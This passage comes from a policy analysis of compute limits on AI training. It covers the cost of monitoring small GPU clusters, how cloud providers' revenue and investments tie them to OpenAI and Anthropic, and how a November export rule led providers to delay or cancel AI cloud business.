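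Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. Renting 760 H100s for a year costs about $10 million to $20 million, and an authority could probably examine every customer who spends that much. Renting eight for a year costs $105,000 to $210,000, which many university groups and start-ups can afford. Barnett's simulation of past innovations suggests that the limit would have to be about eight H100s to rule out half of them. At that level, a know-your-customer (KYC) system would produce far more reports than anyone could investigate.

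### What providers stand to lose

Cloud companies earn money when customers use chips, so enforcing a limit costs them revenue. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that OpenAI almost certainly supplied about 20% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from Anthropic. If such a large customer explained a suspicious pattern of chip use, the provider would have strong reasons to accept the explanation.

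Some providers have also invested in the developers they serve. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Amazon built a data centre campus in Indiana with about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, mainly or entirely for Anthropic. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would reduce the value of its own investment and need another user for the chips.

A provider that competes with its customer has an incentive to enforce a limit on that customer. Google and SpaceX could gain if Anthropic's research slowed, so they might enforce a limit on Anthropic more eagerly than one on themselves. They could also learn about Anthropic's plans from detailed monitoring. It would be safer if providers reported only chip counts and hours, and independent auditors examined what the jobs were for.

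The November rule suggests that providers will turn away business when the law threatens their own access to chips. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese companies without a licence risks future export restrictions. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in the rule's first 16 days, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that providers or customers had delayed or cancelled. Some of it may return once BIS grants licences. A provider has much less reason to turn away business under a voluntary scheme such as the Cloud Security Act, because it could report nothing and keep both the customer and its chips.
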